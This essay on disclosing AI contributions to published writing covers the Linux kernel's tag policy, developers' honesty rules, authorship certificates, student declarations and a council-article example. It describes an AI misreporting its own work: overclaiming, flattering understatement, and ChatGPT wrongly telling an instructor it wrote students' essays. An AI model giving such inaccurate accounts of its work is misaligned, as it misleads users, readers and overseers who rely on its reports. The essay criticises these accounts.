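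LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether a serious defect came from a model, and that companies could escape the kernel's licence because it relies on copyright, which in the US protects only what people wrote. The first objection is fair, though the record was already poor when it covered 10% of changes. The second goes too far, because the human-written parts keep their protection, and losing track of which parts those are makes a lawsuit harder but not impossible.

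The documentation also has a rule for the assistants themselves, which the change did not remove. An assistant that could not build or test its fix has to say so explicitly, because maintainers waste time on untested work. This is arguably a better disclosure than the tag was, because a reviewer learns from it that the fix still needs testing, which she could not tell from "an LLM helped".

Torvalds gave a good example the same month, when he posted his own patches to speed up file reading. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), he said that Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers still found a fault in the patches, but they knew which parts a person had done.

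### Anthropic's and OpenAI's honesty rules

Developers also publish rules for what their models may claim. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should basically never lie to or deceive the people it deals with, including through statements that are technically true but chosen to mislead. Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, as a conscientious professional would be. Claude must never deny being an AI to somebody who sincerely asks, even if a business has given it another name and personality.

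These rules cover sincere claims that Claude makes on its own behalf. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude isn't lying when it argues one side, because both of them know what the essay is. Likewise, when Claude ghostwrites "I was delighted to meet you all" for a mayor, it makes no claim about its own delight. But drafting a false authorship declaration for a client would break a separate rule, because Anthropic also expects Claude not to deceive third parties on a client's behalf.

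OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for how models behave. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Most of its guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override. Under the honesty default in the 2025 versions, the model should not mislead the user by stating something untrue or by withholding a fact that would materially change her understanding. The user could override this default, for example to play a game, but a developer could not. A shop could therefore give its assistant a persona but not have it lie to customers about being an AI.

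Both companies mainly protect the person in the conversation. If the reporter asked what the assistant had done, she would get a truthful answer. But the newspaper's readers are not in the conversation, and neither company gives a formula for dividing credit in a document that readers will see. That leaves open who should decide what readers are told.

### Who should decide what readers hear

#### The assistant always volunteers its share

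The argument for having the assistant automatically attach a note to everything it helps with is that people can't be relied on to disclose its help themselves. They forget which ideas came from a chatbot, and they have reasons to keep quiet.

Automatic credit lines have worked badly because the assistant doesn't know where its text will go or what will happen to it. If a reporter discarded the assistant's summary and wrote a new one, a note crediting the assistant with the summary would be false. Adding the note to everything would also put it on shopping lists and condolence letters. Users who found it embarrassing or pointless would delete it, as the existence of guides to switching off Claude Code's credit line suggests.

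The assistant avoids these problems if it volunteers the information to the *user*. After writing the summary, it could add one sentence for the reporter: "I left out the vote on parking, so you may want to check whether readers need it." She would then know which editorial choice the assistant had made.

#### The user decides, because the work is hers

The user knows about the photograph, the editor and the other chatbot, and she answers for the article. The case for leaving disclosure to her also rests on the argument about ghostwriting. When a mayor signs a speech that an aide wrote, listeners rely on the belief that the mayor stands behind it, which is true if the mayor has read the speech, agrees with it and would defend it. Some listeners may also think the mayor wrote it, but that matters very little. The same reasoning applies if a model replaces the aide, so by this argument a user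 who adopts the text in the same way deceives nobody.

The argument holds only if the person has really adopted the work. The contributor with "no clue what any in here does" has signed something he can't defend, and a reviewer who trusts his signature wrongly assumes he can. The argument also fails when the reader cares about the effort or skill behind the work, as a teacher does when she marks an essay.

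Silence about AI use is most clearly misleading when the publication asks about it. If a journal requires a declaration, or a guest columnist must confirm that she used no AI, a writer who used AI and leaves the box empty is giving a false answer to a direct question. She may think the rule is silly, as many do, but her readers and editors are entitled to assume that she followed it.

The practical objection is that users who are free to decide mostly don't disclose the AI's help. Few participants in the postcard experiment credited the AI, and the kernel got 10% disclosure even with a rule. This does no harm if nobody needs the information, but someone might need it for the council summary.

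#### The place of publication decides

Editors and maintainers know what their readers rely on, so they are well placed to say what those readers need to be told. A venue's rule also settles the ghostwriting dispute, because everyone who publishes there has agreed to it. Following the rule looks like the best of the three answers wherever a clear one exists.

Often no disclosure rule applies, or the assistant doesn't know which one does. A reporter might sell the article to two newspapers with opposite policies. Rules also go out of date quickly. An agent that learned the kernel's summer rule would still add a tag the project no longer asks for, and one that learned the spring rule would also add a model name.

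The kernel's documentation suggests a way around this. It instructs AI tools to read the project's current instructions before they start, so that they don't depend on what they learned in training. A newspaper could do the same by putting its AI policy into the instructions of its reporters' assistant. The assistant could then apply the newspaper's rules, for example that translations get a line at the foot of the page and spelling corrections don't.

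However, a rule sets only a minimum, which may be low. EU law lets the newspaper print the checked summary without mentioning AI. An assistant that only followed the law would have no reason to mention that it had chosen what went into the summary, which is what an editor would most want to know before deciding whether it was fit to print.

On balance, the assistant should follow the disclosure rule of the place where the work will appear, if it knows the rule, and otherwise leave the decision to the user. Either way, it should tell the user accurately what it did and refuse to make a false statement in its own name. This won't stop a user who is determined to hide the AI's part, but an assistant that sees only its own conversation can't police that anyway.

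### Three statements about the council article

Suppose that the reporter, still in the same conversation, asks the assistant to describe its part in the article. It could give any of these answers:

- **Too much:** "I wrote this article about the council meeting, based on interviews with councillors."
- **Too little:** "I helped with the English."
- **Accurate:** "I translated the Portuguese text you gave me into English and wrote the 150-word summary, including the choice of what to leave out. I don't know how the Portuguese text came about, and I haven't seen any images or any changes made after this conversation."

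The first answer would mislead readers, although the assistant did choose every English word on the page. "Wrote" covers the reporting as well as the wording, and the mention of interviews makes this worse, so a reader would conclude that the assistant had worked out what the story was. If the newspaper printed that answer, a councillor who felt misquoted might blame the translation for the reporter's mistake, or the reporter for a translation error.

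The second answer is true but misleading. Most people would take it to mean that the assistant had corrected grammar, when it had chosen which of the council's decisions to put in the summary. This breaks Anthropic's rule against technically true statements that create a false impression. Modest answers like this are easy to accept because they sound polite and please the user, who gets more of the credit.

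In the third answer, the assistant names both tasks and identifies the one that required its judgement. It also states the limits of what it knows. "The Portuguese text you gave me" is clumsier than "your Portuguese text", but the assistant knows only that the user supplied the text, not that the user wrote it. Because the answer describes only the conversation, it stays true if the editor later rewrites the summary.

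The assistant's description would make a poor disclosure line for readers, who don't know what "this conversation" means, so the reporter has to rewrite it. She knows that she wrote the Portuguese herself and that somebody removed a car from the photograph, so she can add those facts and drop the assistant's caveats. She should also update the line if the editor changed much.

### Harder requests

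#### "What percentage of this did you write?"

The assistant's share of the council page is 100% if the translated words count as its own and 20% if they don't. An answer of "about 40%" would be a made-up compromise that matches neither way of counting. The assistant could give both figures, explain what each one counts, and ask what the number is for.

If a form requires a single number, the assistant should use the form's definition and suggest a brief explanation beside it. If the form has no definition, the reporter could enter "20% (AI wrote the summary and translated the rest)", which is awkward but won't mislead anyone who reads the brackets.

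The figure also changes after the conversation ends. If the editor replaced 30 of the 150 summary words, the lower figure would fall from 20% to 16%. An assistant that can run code could calculate this by comparing its draft with the published text, which is much better than estimating from memory. Neither figure measures who deserves the credit. If the user wants to know that, a list of tasks will help her more.

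#### "Confirm that a person wrote this"

An assistant can never confirm that a human wrote a text somebody pastes in, because it wasn't there when the text was written and models have trouble recognising even their own work. It can offer to look at evidence, such as dated drafts or a writing log, and say whether that evidence is consistent with the author's account. For example, it can check whether four drafts develop gradually over three weeks.

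If the assistant produced the text, the certificate would be false. The ghostwriting argument that applied to the mayor's speech covers only text that the user can truthfully adopt as her own statement, so it doesn't cover this certificate. The assistant also knows that the certificate is false, so writing it would help deceive whoever asked her for it. The assistant should decline and offer a true sentence, perhaps "I wrote this in Portuguese and AI translated it". That sentence is also safer for her, because a watermark in the translation could contradict the certificate.

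Light corrections are less clear-cut. A writer whose assistant fixed four commas could reasonably tell friends that she wrote the essay herself. If a magazine asks her to certify that she used no AI, she can't truthfully do so, and the assistant should point out the difference between the two claims before she signs.

#### A student's declaration

Suppose a student discussed her history essay with an assistant for an hour, took her main argument from one of its suggestions, and then wrote every sentence herself. Her university asks on a form whether she used AI "to write" the essay, and she asks the assistant to help her fill it in.

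The literal answer is no, but a university that asks this presumably wants to know whose work it is marking, and the argument earns most of the marks. The assistant should remind her where the argument came from, because she may have forgotten, as people in the memory experiment often did. It could then suggest a sentence for the form's free-text box: "An AI assistant suggested the main argument; I did the research and wrote the text."

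The assistant should add that it can't see her other sessions or tools, so the list may be incomplete. It also has only her word that she did the research, so it should present that as her claim.

She might refuse and ask for "I did not use AI" instead. The assistant should decline to write that line and explain why, but it has no good reason to stop helping with her footnotes or to contact the university. It might have misunderstood the course rules, and she may have permission it doesn't know about. If she is set on lying, she can type the line herself, so declining doesn't prevent much, but she can't later say the assistant told her it was the right answer.

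#### A stranger asks, "Did you write this?"

In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It answered yes for many of them, and he withheld grades. Those answers were not evidence of authorship, because ChatGPT had no record of other people's conversations and no reliable way to recognise text it had generated.

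A reader who pastes the council article into a chatbot is in the same position. The assistant should say that it has no access to other conversations and can't tell from the text whether AI helped write it, but that the newspaper can answer that. It shouldn't guess from the style, because a remark such as "this does read like AI" could end up in a complaint against the reporter, backed by the assistant's apparent expertise.

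The question is different if the assistant answers readers' emails for the newspaper and a reader asks whether it wrote the article. She may want to know both whether she is writing to a machine and whether a machine wrote the news. Both developers' rules imply that the assistant must answer the first question truthfully, whatever name the newspaper has given it.

The second involves the reporter's and the newspaper's business, which the assistant may have a duty to keep private. It can decline to discuss how the newspaper produces its articles, as long as it doesn't imply that no AI was involved. If the newspaper has told it what to disclose, it should pass that on and attribute it to the newspaper, since the assistant answering the email probably isn't the one that did the translation and has no memory of it. Otherwise, the best reply is to say that it is an AI assistant, doesn't know how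 the article was made, and will forward the question to the editor.
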